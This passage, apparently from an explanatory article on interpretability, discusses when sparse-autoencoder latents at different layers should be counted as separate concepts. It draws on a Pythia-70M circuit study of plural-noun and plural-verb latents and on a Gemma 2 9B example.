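| Estimating how many subjects a suite covers | one group at a stated level of detail, with a separate check for missing subjects |
| Finding every place where the model represents a concept | each latent that carries it, including specific latents that have absorbed it |
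| Tracing a computation | usually one latent at one layer |

### One concept at two layers

Someone tracing a circuit has good reason to count latents at different layers separately. Solinsky and Pakhomov hold that a latent's meaning comes from its causes and effects, which differ between layers. A signal at layer 8, unlike one that first appears at layer 12, can influence the computations at layers 9 to 11.

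In their study, a Pythia-70M latent for plural nouns is active on the subject at the first layer, and a latent for plural verbs is active on the last token at the sixth. Setting the noun latent to its singular value in plural sentences moved the verb latent, on average, 75% of the way to its own singular value. Both latents concern the plural, but merging them would remove the step in which attention carries the information from the noun to the position where the model predicts the verb.

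Latents in different layers can have the same function, though. Solinsky and Pakhomov also found verb latents in later layers that directly match directions in the unembedding matrix, which turns the final vector into scores for the next token. They argue that researchers should identify these latents with that matrix rather than with the layers where they appear. Near-identical latents also made their circuits harder to read. They grouped latents at the same place that shared more than 60% of their connections, and left out the diagram for their longest sentences because it was too complex.

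Circuit analysis therefore justifies separate entries for latents at two layers when a component between those layers changes the signal or moves it to another token. If the residual stream only carries the signal forward, one entry is enough, as long as it lists the layers at which other components read the signal. The latents for "same" at layers 8 and 12 of Gemma 2 9B would need two entries if the model turns a marker for the English word into a more general idea of sameness between those layers, but only one if the marker stays unchanged in the stream.
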